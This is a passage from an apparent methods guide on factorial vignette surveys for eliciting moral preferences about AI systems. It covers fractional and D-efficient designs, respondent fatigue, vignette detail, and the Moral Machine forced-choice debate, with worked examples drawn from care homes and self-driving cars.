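Using a fraction of the vignettes helps when the full set is too large for the sample. With four more two-level factors, the care-home survey would have 768 vignettes and about three ratings of each. Auspurg and Hinz recommend at least five respondents per vignette, because researchers cannot tell from a single rating how much reflects the case and how much reflects the habits of the person who gave it. In a survey by Weeber and colleagues on discrimination by landlords, people gave 4,408 ratings for 1,024 vignettes, about four each,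 which is enough to estimate average effects but too few to draw conclusions about any single case.

### How much a fraction confounds

Statisticians grade fractions by their resolution, which Julia Kleinewiese explains in the journal issue edited by Verneuer-Emre and colleagues. At Resolution III, main effects are separate from one another, but some are aliased with two-way interactions. At Resolution IV, main effects are also separate from all two-way interactions, but some of those interactions are aliased with each other, as in the care-home half fraction. At Resolution V, all main effects and two-way interactions are separate from one another.

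Fang and colleagues used a Resolution IV half fraction for their four two-level factors, the same kind as in the care-home example. They write that main effects may be confounded with two-factor interactions, and that this is no problem because they do not analyze interactions among these factors. If the design really is Resolution IV, its main effects are not confounded with two-factor interactions. But their reasoning is still wrong, because leaving an interaction out of the analysis does not remove it from people's answers. Confounding is harmless only when the ignored interaction is close to zero, and their own data show that interactions can be large on this topic. Respondents in the role of reader thought disclosure less necessary when the writer had deliberately steered the AI, while those in the role of writer did not.

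### Random and D-efficient selection

Random selection is simpler, but the size of chance correlations between factors depends on how often the researcher draws. If each care-home respondent gets a new random draw of eight of the 48 vignettes, the correlation between two factors will typically be around 0.02 across all 2,400 ratings. If the researcher draws 24 vignettes once and uses them for everyone, the typical correlation is around 0.15. Recruiting more respondents will not reduce it, because they will all rate the same unbalanced set.

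D-efficient selection replaces the lucky draw with a search. A computer tries many sets of vignettes and keeps the one with the highest score on this formula:

D-efficiency = 100 × |X′X|^(1/p) ÷ n

Here X is a table with a row for each of the n selected vignettes. Its p columns are a column of ones for the average rating and one column for each effect to be estimated. X′X is X multiplied by a copy of itself with rows and columns exchanged, and the vertical bars stand for the determinant of that product, a single number that summarizes it. The determinant is largest when every level appears equally often and the factors are uncorrelated. It falls to zero when one column duplicates another.

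If a researcher varies only secrecy and capacity and can use four vignettes, each combination can appear once. The determinant is then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Its cube root is 4, and dividing that by the number of vignettes gives 1, which is a score of 100. Suppose the researcher then replaces the resident who has capacity and made no request with a second resident who has capacity and made one. Three of the four residents have now asked for secrecy, and the two factors are correlated, so the determinant drops to 32 and the score to 79. If two residents have both features and two have neither, the researcher cannot separate the features' effects, and the score is 0.

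Methodologists regard a score above 90 as sufficient. The 132 vignettes that Schenk and colleagues selected from their 384 scored 99. But the score covers only the effects the researcher lists in advance. The care-home half fraction scores 100 if the researcher lists only main effects and 0 if the list includes all the two-way interactions, because some columns are then identical.

Software can also select vignettes that leave more effects aliased than researchers expect. Kleinewiese used a common set of programs to select 16 of 256 vignettes with eight two-level factors. She made three selections, asking the programs to keep one, three or five particular interactions separate. All three scored 100 and kept those interactions separate, but some other interactions were aliased with main effects, so the designs were Resolution III. She recommends using Resolution V where possible, and otherwise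 checking and publishing the list of aliased effects.

A resolution V design can require many vignettes, but it doesn't always. With four factors of four levels each, Kleinewiese needed 16 of 256 vignettes to estimate main effects alone and 128 to estimate all two-way interactions as well. Adding a two-level factor doubled the full set to 512, but 128 vignettes were still enough. With a second two-level factor, she needed 256 of 1,024.

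| Selection for the care home | Different vignettes | Ratings per vignette | Effects the researcher can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 48 | 50 | All main effects and interactions |
| Half fraction, I = ABCD | 24 | 100 | Main effects and interactions with risk, but not the paired interactions among the other four factors |
| One random draw for everyone | 24 | 100 | Depends on the draw |
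| A new random draw for each respondent | 48 | About 50 | Nearly the same as the full factorial |
| D-efficient selection | 24 | 100 | The effects listed in advance, if the score is high |

Treischl and Wolbring recommend designs such as D-efficient ones, especially when the full set of vignettes is large and the sample is small. Among the studies they reviewed, 71 percent of those published from 2000 to 2004 selected vignettes at random, compared with 25 percent of those published after 2014.

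### Assigning decks and limiting fatigue

The researcher should mix the levels within each deck. If all the high-risk vignettes were in two of the six decks, nobody would rate both high and low risks, and differences between groups of respondents could be mistaken for effects of risk. In the care-home survey, each deck of eight vignettes can contain four with a request for secrecy and four without, and the other two-level factors can be split the same way. Each deck can also include all three levels of risk, though not equally often, because eight is not divisible by three. Each respondent then gets a random deck and sees its vignettes in random order.

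Larger decks yield more ratings for the same recruitment cost, but people tire. Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues (2011) tested how much people can manage in *The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples* by asking 1,634 people in Germany whether fictitious employees earned too little or too much. Each respondent rated a randomly assigned deck of 10, 20 or 30 vignettes with five, eight or 12 factors. Less educated respondents gave less consistent ratings when they had many vignettes to judge. More factors reduced consistency only in large decks. Only 17 people dropped out during the vignettes, and respondents left 1.4 percent of the vignettes unrated, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that a deck was short enough.

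A survey of students can easily underestimate this problem. If less educated people lose track in a long deck, secrecy and capacity will seem to matter less to them, and the researcher may mistake their tiredness for a difference in values. Sauer and colleagues conclude that surveys of the general population should limit the number of both vignettes and factors. Recent studies of AI mostly do, with Schenk and colleagues using decks of six vignettes, Weeber and colleagues eight, and Chow and colleagues ten.

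Readers can look for fatigue by checking whether a study compared early and late answers. Chow and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to seek help fell by 0.009 points on a five-point scale with each further vignette. They suspect fatigue, but the decline was tiny and not statistically significant. A steady average can also hide fatigue, because tired respondents may start to ignore some factors while their average rating stays the same. Schenk and colleagues more usefully tested whether the effects of the agent's type, gender and organization changed with the position of the vignette, and found no significant change.

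### Piloting and preregistering

A pilot tests the survey on a few people before the researcher pays for the full sample. Cognitive interviews, in which people explain how they understand each vignette, can reveal that respondents think a 60 percent chance means the system is broken, or that they assume the daughter already knows. Schenk and colleagues settled on six vignettes per person after such pretests. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) used one informal pilot and four formal ones. In the second formal pilot, participants had to spend at least five seconds on each vignette. The survey took noticeably longer and participants liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule and recorded response times instead.

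A pilot also helps to set the sample size. Chow and colleagues ran three pilots with 24 people in all, then used the variation in the ratings to simulate the full study 1,000 times. They found that 200 participants would give at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect a quarter as large as the residual standard deviation, the spread in ratings that their model left unexplained.

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For the care home study, the plan should include the wording of all vignettes, the decks, the number of respondents, the rules for excluding people and the interactions the researcher intends to test. Five factors form ten pairs. If no pair interacted and the researcher tested all ten at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 40 percent. If the plan names the interaction between secrecy and capacity,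 readers can tell that the researcher predicted it and did not pick it from ten results afterward. Schenk and colleagues did not preregister their experiment.

Authors should publish the selected vignettes even if they did not preregister. Treischl and Wolbring found that a growing number of papers do not report how the researchers chose their vignettes from the full set. Without that information, readers cannot work out which effects are aliased, and they may mistake an ignored interaction for a finding about what people value.

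## How much detail a vignette should give

Besides its factors, a vignette contains background that every respondent reads, and the researcher has to decide how much of it to write. The care-home vignette, for example, doesn't say what the nurse does after the system tells her that Mrs. Novak has stopped taking her tablets, so respondents will imagine different things. Suppose 60 percent imagine the nurse talking it over with Mrs. Novak and rate the system's action 5.4, while 40 percent imagine the nurse hiding the tablets in her food and rate it 3.1. The average is about 4.5, and the public would seem divided over the system, even though the two groups may agree about both cases and differ only in what they imagined.

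A sentence about the nurse would settle the matter, but the result would then apply only to homes where nurses behave that way. The sentence could also suggest things the researcher did not intend. A nurse who sits with Mrs. Novak for an hour makes the home sound kind and well staffed, so respondents may trust its system more.

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues reran well-known vignette experiments with different amounts of detail. They found fewer trade-offs than is often expected in political science, where researchers usually assume that added context reduces both experimental control and generality. There is no general rule for how long a vignette should be, so researchers have to find out which missing facts matter in their own case.

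### What respondents assume

Respondents fill gaps in a vignette with details that usually accompany the stated ones in the real world. For example, they assume that a resident with dementia forgot her tablets. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that calling a country "a democracy" changed people's beliefs about where it was. Such assumptions can distort an experiment's results, but they found signs that researchers were aware of this in only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

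They recommend detecting these assumptions with a placebo test, which checks for an effect that should not exist. The researcher asks respondents about a background fact that the varied detail could not have changed, such as which continent the country is on. If the answers differ between versions, respondents have inferred more than the researcher told them.

### One extra phrase

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much a little added context changes the moral judgments of people and language models. In one of their base dilemmas, a criminal gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. A "consequentialist" version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. An "emotional" version adds a recording of the hostages screaming and pleading. In a "relational" version,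 the hostages are the respondent's own family. In every version, the options are to kill the leader, which breaks a moral rule, or to refuse.

The researchers surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, about 20 such dilemmas. Each person saw one version of each dilemma and chose one of the two actions. On average, 57 percent chose to break the rule in the base versions. For each dilemma, they subtracted the base version's share from the share in each contextual version, then averaged the differences.

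| Added context | Average shift toward breaking the rule | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 8.3 points | 4 to 13 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points | 4 to 18 |
| A person close to the respondent | 12.2 points | 5 to 19 |

In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer also gave 22 language models a larger set of 302 dilemmas. Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. On average, spelling out the consequences moved the models most and closeness moved them least, the reverse of what happened with people. The survey had asked people to answer from intuition, and Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people who do so respond more to feelings and family than to calculation. But the intervals in the table overlap so much that the order for people could be due to chance.

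They also report that a model can agree with people about the base dilemmas without reacting to context as people do. GPT-4o Mini had the highest agreement, 65 percent. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35 percent, yet its shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three kinds of context. But the human data are too sparse to rank models by their shifts. If the versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people judged each one, so the shift for a single dilemma has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift.

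The added phrases also did more than make the vignettes consequentialist or emotional. The recording implies that the hostages are still alive, and mentioning further crimes increases the number of people who would benefit from the killing. Consequentialist and emotional versions were 10 to 12 words longer than the base versions, which averaged 36 words. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test the models with morally irrelevant additions, so some of the shift might come simply from adding text. They told human respondents not to assume unstated details, but Dafoe and colleagues had little success with a similar request to think in the abstract.

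Even so, the shifts in human responses matter for anyone who uses such surveys to guide an AI system. A phrase that moves 12 percent of respondents can reverse the majority on a closely divided question. The approval rate for an act therefore applies to one wording of the vignette, and a developer should check that it holds across several versions before treating it as the public's view.

### Agent, deed and consequence

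The Agent-Deed-Consequence model is one guide to what a vignette needs to mention. According to the model, people make moral judgments by quickly evaluating a person's character and intentions (the agent), the act itself (the deed) and its results (the consequence), then combining the three. These are the respective concerns of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. Trolley cases usually leave out the agent's character. If the model is right, respondents will fill it in themselves, and may assume a worse character for someone who pushes a man off a bridge than for someone who throws a switch.

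*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) tested the model with vignettes that state all three components. In one, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her, and he either tells her what the doctor said or lies. Two weeks later, he turns out to be healthy, or he is ill and his wife has symptoms too. In the other vignette, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the jewels. The instructor then calms the thief or cripples him, and everyone else on board survives or dies.

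In the first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of the syphilis case. In the second, 786 others rated one version of each case. The table shows how much each positive description raised moral acceptability on a ten-point scale.

| Change in the vignette | Syphilis, first experiment | Syphilis, second experiment | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good instead of bad agent | 1.86 | 2.05 | 0.50 |
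| Good instead of bad deed | 4.44 | 4.17 | 1.46 |
| Good instead of bad consequence | 0.55 | 1.21 | 2.93 |

All three components mattered in both cases, but the deed had the largest effect in the syphilis case and the consequence in the hijacking case. Dubljević and colleagues conclude that the weight of each component depends on the context, including how much is at stake. The experiments cannot isolate the effect of the stakes because the two stories differ in almost everything else. Crippling an armed hijacker is easier to defend than lying to one's wife about a disease she may have, which could explain why the deed had a smaller effect in the hijacking case.

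Their pretests also show that respondents can reinterpret a fact the vignette states outright. When the loyal husband lied, several people reasoned that perhaps he had been loyal only because he never had a chance to cheat. This may explain why loyalty raised ratings more when he told the truth than when he lied.

Dubljević and colleagues started with seven vignettes and used only these two. They dropped one that experts found implausible and two more because people in interviews kept asking for clarification. For the remaining four, they asked respondents to rate the agent, the deed or the consequence on its own. In two of these vignettes, respondents did not notice the intended differences. A check like this is worth looking for, since a factor can seem unimportant only because respondents did not perceive it as the researcher intended.

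### What ordinary cases add

*Morality on the road* (2025) applied the model to everyday driving, in a survey of 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent is late taking a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Philosophers who favored different moral theories did not differ significantly in how they weighed the three components. Their average ratings, on a ten-point scale, were:

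| Parent | Stops at the light | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive | 4.7 | 2.9 |

An abusive parent who obeyed the traffic signal scored about the same as a caring parent who ran it. This makes sense if respondents were judging the whole person, but the scores would be a strange basis for programming a car. A self-driving car can't know how its passenger treats a child, and it should stop at the light either way. If the vignette left out the parent's character, though, respondents might guess it from the driving, so a survey about self-driving cars should describe the passenger in the same neutral terms throughout.

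In the other everyday scenario, a man who is kind or resentful toward a stray dog drives his mother's cat to an animal hospital, obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident. Here, by contrast, the components explained almost none of the variation in ratings, and the researchers excluded the scenario from their later tests. An everyday setting does not guarantee a good vignette, and results from one traffic case may not apply to another.

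Vignettes about ordinary situations can reveal concerns that people give less weight when lives are at stake. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 young adults on a university campus to rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant various considerations were to a car's decision. In life-and-death situations, they rated avoiding damage to the car at 2.0 and obeying the law at 2.4. In ordinary driving, these ratings rose to 3.8 and 3.1, while physical harm fell from 4.6 to 3.9. A developer who took the weights from fatal crashes alone would undervalue the law in ordinary driving, which is nearly all the driving a car does. However, the ratings do not show how much damage to the car people would accept to avoid a small risk of injury.

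Gros and colleagues also asked people to explain their answers and name anything missing. About half thought the list of considerations was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. The study also separated several reasons for protecting a child: the child may be less able to get out of the way, has had less of a life so far, and would leave grieving parents. A vignette that only uses the word "child" mixes these reasons together. A car programmed to protect people who cannot get out of the way would also protect a frail 80-year-old, but one programmed to favor people with more years ahead would not.

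### The realism critique of trolley cases

Bauman and colleagues argue that answers to trolley cases tell us little about moral judgment outside the survey. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* summarizes their three complaints. The cases lack experimental realism because respondents do not take them seriously, and mundane realism because nothing like them happens in everyday life. They also lack psychological realism, meaning they may not prompt the thinking people use in real moral situations. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* warns that mental processes suited to everyday life may work badly in strange settings, or that strange settings may prompt people to reason in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

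One reply is that philosophers made the cases artificial on purpose, to isolate a principle from the details of real life. Another is that the familiar pattern of answers does not depend on runaway trolleys and deaths. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports that Gold and colleagues found the same pattern when the harms were lost jobs, lost income or damaged property. This is good evidence that people don't judge the switch and footbridge cases differently merely because lives are at stake.

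A vignette can isolate the factors being studied only if respondents accept what it tells them. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* cites evidence that people are less willing to break moral norms when a dilemma's options and consequences are implausible. Some people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge may doubt that his body would stop a trolley. The paper adds that nobody can say which answers are less biased, since the dilemmas have no agreed solution.

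*Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (Carron, Brigaud and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of leaving out the scenario, using 334 French psychology students and three dilemmas, including the footbridge. Half the students read the usual scenario before answering, and the rest read only the questions. For the footbridge, the questions already mentioned pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley and save five workmen. The scenario mainly added that this was the only way to save the five and that it would work.

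Reading the scenario did not change how appropriate students thought the push was, but it raised their willingness to do it by half a point on a six-point scale. A small part of this increase was associated with a stronger belief that the plan would work and that no better one existed. But across the two groups, students rated the plausibility of there being no better plan at only 2.6 out of 6 on average.

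Such doubts are a bigger problem for a developer than for a philosopher testing a principle, who might fix them with a better story. A real system will almost never know that an action is the only way to save someone. Respondents who hesitate to push may therefore be giving sensible advice about acting under uncertainty, even though the vignette described the outcome as certain.

### Stating risks and choosing a medium

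A vignette for an AI system should describe what the system could know when it acts. *Morality on the road* acknowledges that its vignettes instead revealed whether the driver had an accident. This invites moral luck, the tendency to judge the same risky choice more harshly when it ends badly. A respondent who learns that the car crashed may decide that the driver was reckless, so the consequence changes the judgment of the agent too. The researcher can avoid this by stating a probability, as the care-home vignette does, and leaving out the result. Respondents may still doubt the stated number, so the researcher should also ask what they thought the chance was.

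Changing the medium also changes the amount of detail. A written vignette can mention a pedestrian without giving an age or sex, but a realistic picture usually has to show a particular person. *Morality on the road* cites research in which people were more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than in text. People may behave more realistically in virtual reality, but it can also add sights and sounds, shorten the time to decide, and require people to act instead of judge. Carron and colleagues found that extra information affected people's choices of action but not their judgments, so a fair comparison of media should keep the question and the facts the same.

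### A test for missing facts

Researchers can test whether a gap in a vignette matters by asking respondents what they assumed, then adding the missing fact and seeing whether judgments change. In the care-home survey, the researcher would first ask pilot respondents, "What did you think the nurse would do?" This question should come after the last rating so that it can't influence the ratings. Open answers will show which assumptions are common, and the researcher can then use a multiple-choice question to count how many respondents make each one.

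Comparing the ratings of people who made different assumptions is not enough. Respondents who already dislike the system may picture the nurse hiding the tablets because they dislike it. The researcher therefore needs to assign new respondents at random to different versions:

| Version | Invented average rating |
|---|---|
| Original vignette | 4.5 |
| "The nurse will talk with her but will not make her take the tablets." | 5.4 |
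| "The nurse will hide the tablets in her food." | 3.1 |
| "The home has forty rooms and a small garden." | 4.5 |

The nurse's response changes the rating by 2.3 points, so the vignette needs to mention it. The sentence about the garden is a control and shows that extra text alone made no difference. If 60 percent of the pilot respondents assumed the talk and 40 percent assumed the hidden tablets, that would explain the original result, because the ratings for the two stated versions, weighted in those proportions, average about 4.5, the same as the original. If the two versions had instead scored 4.6 and 4.4 in a survey large enough to detect a real difference, the researcher could safely leave out the nurse's response.

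The researcher should also run a placebo test on the new sentences, such as asking respondents how well staffed they think the home is. If those who read about the talk assume the home is better staffed, part of the 2.3 points may come from that assumption. Stating the staffing level in every version would help separate the effect of the talk from the effect of assumed staffing.

How a vignette should treat a fact that matters depends on what information the system will have. If the system can find out how the nurse will respond, the researcher should make the response a factor, so that the engineers can write a rule for each case. If every home that uses the system forbids hiding medication, the vignette should say so. If practice varies and the system cannot find out what a particular nurse will do, the researcher should tell respondents how often nurses hide tablets, because otherwise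 their answers will depend on guesses.

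## Forced choice and the option of equal treatment: the Moral Machine dispute

A vignette can give respondents every fact they need and still misrepresent their views if it leaves out the answer they would choose. Researchers have argued about this mainly over the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The site used forced choice, meaning visitors could pick only one of two outcomes and could not choose neither or ask for equal treatment. Its users favored the young over the old and women over men. When critics asked similar questions but added equal treatment as a third answer, most people chose equal treatment.

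### How the Moral Machine worked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed decisions that visitors to the Moral Machine website made between June 2016 and December 2017. Each screen showed two versions of the same accident, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Each version killed a different group of one to five characters, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The 20 types of character included babies, doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

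Each session presented 13 accidents and varied nine factors. Six factors described the characters: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Two accidents focused on each of these six. In those 12 accidents, the software set the other three factors at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth accident was completely random.

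Awad and colleagues matched the two groups in each accident closely. When the accident tested gender, a male doctor and a boy might face a female doctor and a girl. When it tested numbers, the larger group had the same characters as the smaller one, plus up to four more. This isolates each factor well, but a visitor who thought gender irrelevant still had to pick a group, and could decide only by whether the car stayed on course or swerved, who was a passenger, or what the crossing signal showed.

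### What its users chose

About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. The team measured each factor by its average marginal component effect (AMCE), here the change in the probability that users spared a group when that feature of the group changed. The strongest effects favored humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In every accident about age, users had to spare either a younger group or an older one, so the AMCE of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time. The weakest effect was for staying on course, at 0.06, which means users chose it about 53 percent of the time. Users also spared a lone dog more often than a lone criminal.

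These effect sizes partly reflect which groups the site set against each other. In the accidents about gender, men always faced women, and in those about age, an older group always faced a younger one. Awad and colleagues expect that adding accidents with the same type on both sides, such as men against men, and giving them equal weight would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. The age effect would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25 even if users' judgments stayed the same. They also expect the effects of the car's course, the passengers and the law to increase.

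The team grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similar preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, where users also favored women and fit people more than elsewhere. Users in countries with greater economic inequality showed a stronger preference for people of high status.

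Estimates for the smallest countries are rough. If 100 people in a country each completed one session, they made about 200 decisions about age, so the country's age effect has a margin of error of around 0.12. The clusters are more trustworthy than the estimate for any single small country in them, because they fit earlier research on cultural differences that used other data.

Visitors to the site were self-selected, and most of those who filled in an optional survey were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match census figures for age, sex, income and education, and only the small effect of being a pedestrian or a passenger changed direction or rank. But reweighting cannot correct for an interest in self-driving cars, and Awad and colleagues caution policymakers against treating the data as the final word on what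 societies want. The large sample made the estimates very precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for age, but it could not correct any bias caused by leaving out an answer that people wanted to give.

### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether people would choose equal treatment if given the option. Their first study had 1,174 respondents in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, roughly representative of each country in age, sex and ethnicity. They asked eight direct questions about how to program cars, one for each Moral Machine factor except species, instead of showing pictures of accidents. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, had to pick between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups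 equally.

Among the half of participants who had to choose between the sexes, 87.7 percent saved women. Among the half who could also choose to treat them equally, 97.9 percent did so. Because participants were randomly assigned, this suggests that only about 2 percent of the first half would have favored either sex if they could have avoided it, and that nearly everyone who saved women did so only because they had to choose. Equal treatment was also the most popular answer to every other question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

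The study's attention checks may have inflated these figures a little. One check asked respondents whether they had been offered the option of equal treatment, and people who had chosen that option were more likely to remember it. The checks removed 22 percent of recruits overall. But if they removed the same share from both halves, and everyone removed from the second half had opposed equal treatment of men and women, support for it would still have been about 77 percent.

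The second study tested whether people liked the third answer because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray reworded that answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Among 843 Americans, 92.6 percent chose it for gender, 88.8 percent for fitness and 84.7 percent for social status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1 percent wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

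In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 percent. This result is weaker than it looks, because the study offered the personal features only as a package. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but was appalled by favoring the rich had to reject both, so we cannot know from this study how many people wanted age alone to count.

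Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race. They argue that the same reasoning applies to the features the site did include.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues concede that visitors could not say outright that a feature should not count. But they argue that visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by the signal or the car's course. If millions had done so, the data would have shown no preference about age.

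A hypothetical example shows how much that "if" matters. Suppose 60 of 100 visitors want cars to ignore age, 30 want them to spare the young and 10 want them to spare the old. If the 60 decide based on the signal or the car's course, they split about evenly, and the choices favor the young by 60 to 40. But if three-quarters of the 60 lean toward the young when forced to choose, the choices favor the young by 75 to 25, which is about what the Moral Machine found. A population in which 75 people really wanted cars to favor the young, and 25 the old, would produce the same result.

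There is some evidence that visitors did what the team suggests, at least for gender. The Moral Machine found only a weak preference for saving women, but 87.7 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to save them when the question gave no other basis for deciding. The two samples also differed in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

In the reply, the team next objects to the wording of Bigman and Gray's first study. The first two answers described killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The team points out that the third could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, which used more neutral wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. Some of that drop may come from the change of sample,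 because the second study used a different online panel and recruited only in the United States. A clean test would randomly assign the two wordings within one survey.

The team also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after a session, where nine sliders let them set how much each factor should matter. The midpoint stood for equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for pedestrians crossing legally. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course, all of which had shown weak effects in the accident scenarios. The sliders and scenarios clearly conflicted only on social status, where users had favored high-status people in the scenarios but chose equal treatment on the sliders. The team suggests that the scenarios had brought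 out a bias that users would probably not want a car to act on.

This is good evidence that the preference for the young is more than a product of forced choice, though it is weaker than one might expect from the number of users. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's own preference, based on the choices they had just made, so a person who left it alone or moved it slightly would appear to confirm the earlier result. The team therefore repeated the analysis with only the sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern. But people often adjust too little from a starting point, a problem that random starting positions would have removed. The users were also the same self-selected visitors.

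### Impartiality and the rules that carry it out

Suppose a car is heading toward a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Even if 97.9 percent of people want equal treatment, an engineer still doesn't know what to program the car to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics do not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing but does not select an outcome, so the car also needs a decision rule.

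Several rules are impartial, but they can lead to different people dying. If the car always stays on course, the woman dies because she happens to be in the way. If it draws lots, she and the man each have an even chance of dying. If cars alternate between staying on course and swerving, whether she dies depends on what the car did in the last such accident. The first rule may not treat the two people equally, since she has no chance of surviving, but it does ignore who they are.

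Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people how to program a car that must run over either a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. Respondents could name a victim or choose an impartial rule. Each dilemma appeared three times, with the rule being inaction, random choice or alternation, so everyone judged nine cases. The paper's printed example, which uses alternation, states that the car would be killing the doctor or the homeless person. This wording counters the objection that the impartial answer hides the deaths.

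Respondents chose the impartial rule in 89.54 percent of the gender cases, 73.53 percent of the status cases and 41.17 percent of the age cases. In the remaining age cases, they all spared the child. With 102 people, the age figure could be off by up to ten points either way, so the study cannot establish that most of the public would favor children. It does show that support for impartiality is far lower for age than for gender. A comparison with Bigman and Gray's two wordings points the same way:

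| The impartial answer | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Support falls from row to row in both columns, by about 8 points for gender but 36 for age. The rows come from different samples, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, the obvious reading is that almost everyone who says gender should not count means it, while many who agree that a child and an old person deserve equal treatment change their minds when they see what that involves.

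Inaction attracted the most support of the three rules, at 76.14 percent, followed by random choice at 66.99 percent and alternation at 61.11 percent. Inaction had mattered little as a factor in the Moral Machine. People may not care much whether a car swerves, yet accept staying on course as a way to avoid picking a victim. Paulo and colleagues never offered the three rules side by side, so their figures show only how often people chose each rule over naming a victim. A survey that let people choose among the rules might produce a different favorite.

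A rule that sounds fair can also fail in cases its supporters did not have in mind. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule of inaction would kill both, and a lottery over all three outcomes might do the same. To prevent the needless death, the car must first narrow its options to those that save the most lives and then draw lots between them.

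### Lotteries and coin flips

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, found that many people chose a lottery even when the options clearly differed. Researchers often assume that people do this only when they see no difference between the options. In one vignette, a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Of 389 Americans, 67.6 percent wanted it to kill the one, but 30.6 percent wanted a random draw, which gives the pair no better chance than the single person. In another, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two Covid-19 patients, one aged 50 with a 75 percent chance of survival and the other aged 59 with an 85 percent chance. Of 372 people, 51.1 percent wanted the algorithm to decide at random.

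Some of them may have wanted to avoid the decision. Bodenschatz and colleagues think this was not the main reason, because in a related experiment 50 percent of 72 German students rated a person who drew lots as the most moral of three deciders, while 45.8 percent chose the one who had harmed the fewest people. This shows that many people admire those who draw lots, but not why people choose a lottery themselves, since the raters had no decision to avoid.

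The effect of forced choice on the totals is easier to see in a study of kidney allocation. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Sixty people had to pick a patient in each of 15 questions. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and they did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

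A common way to handle such answers is to drop them. Another is to count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient, on the theory that undecided people would have split evenly. If either method were sound, it would reproduce the result of forced choice. Neither did:

| Treatment of the answers | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
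| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

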